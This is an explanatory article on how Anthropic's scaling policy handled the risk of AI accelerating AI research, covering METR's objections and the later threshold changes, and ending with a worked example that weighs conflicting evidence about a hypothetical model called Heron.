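Anthropic did consider acceleration in February. The report's recommendations for the industry covered AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. The company also tracked how fast its models were improving and estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. But it based its overall risk assessment on the limits of what the model could do. METR's objection is strong because Anthropic's own definition of the danger included acceleration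 without full automation.

METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements on March 25. On April 2, Anthropic published a more exact threshold, which can be met if the pace of progress doubles, even without full automation. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes this change to further discussion and doesn't mention METR. METR's objection about partial automation appears in both its original review and the version it updated to reflect Anthropic's expected corrections.

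The July version of the policy says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It adds that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible.

By September, Anthropic had a more complete argument for rating the risk from Mythos 5.1 automating AI research as low. It said that the model remained well below the company's human researchers and that its effect on the pace of internal research was in line with current trends. The point about pace addresses METR's objection, but it is only as reassuring as the trend itself, and by November METR estimated that the pace had nearly doubled.

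### A verdict on conflicting evidence

Suppose a company has to assess a new model called Heron. Its policy requires stronger safeguards if Heron could replace the whole research staff or if AI has doubled the pace of progress. The company has five results:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatically scored research tasks | 92%, above the best human score |
| Open-ended projects graded by experts | None of six accepted |
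| Randomized trial on building experiments | 2.5x as fast (interval 1.8x to 3.5x) |
| Survey of research staff | Median gain of 5x |
| Capability trend | 1.6x the old slope (interval 1.0x to 2.6x) |

Heron probably can't replace the staff. The 92% shows it is very good at tasks with a clear goal and a scorer, but the expert-graded projects are closer to the staff's work. Six straight rejections rule out a success rate of 40% or more with 95% confidence, and a replacement for the whole staff would have to succeed much more often than that. Before accepting this conclusion, the company should check that the experts rejected the papers because the research was poor, and not because of software failures or a lack of computing power.

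The evidence about pace is harder to interpret. If building takes up 40% of a researcher's time, as in the filtering project, and AI helps with nothing else, the trial's 2.5x speedup amounts to an overall gain of 1.3x by Amdahl's law. If AI helps equally with everything, the overall gain is 2.5x. The survey's 5x is probably too high, so the company can use it as a rough ceiling.

The next step is to convert these gains into a pace of progress, with a labor exponent between 0.4 and 0.55 and no unusual growth in computing power. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods contribute equally to progress, so the overall pace is the average of 1 and the speedup in methods:

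| Gain in researchers' output | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.3x | About 1.1x |
| 2.5x | 1.2x to 1.3x |
| 5x | 1.5x to 1.7x |

Even the survey's figure doesn't imply a doubling. But the measured trend of 1.6x is steeper than the trial's result would suggest, and the trend's interval includes 2x. Either AI helps in ways the trial didn't measure, or something else, such as hiring, has also sped up progress.

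The company should therefore conclude that Heron doesn't meet the threshold for replacing its staff, and that AI has probably not doubled the pace, though the evidence can't rule this out. It should check its records of staff and computing power, and run a second trial on designing experiments and analyzing results. If added staff and computing power explain why the trend is steeper than expected, the company can keep its present safeguards until the next model. If they don't, it should start putting the stronger safeguards in place, because it could take many months for the trend to show whether the pace has doubled.
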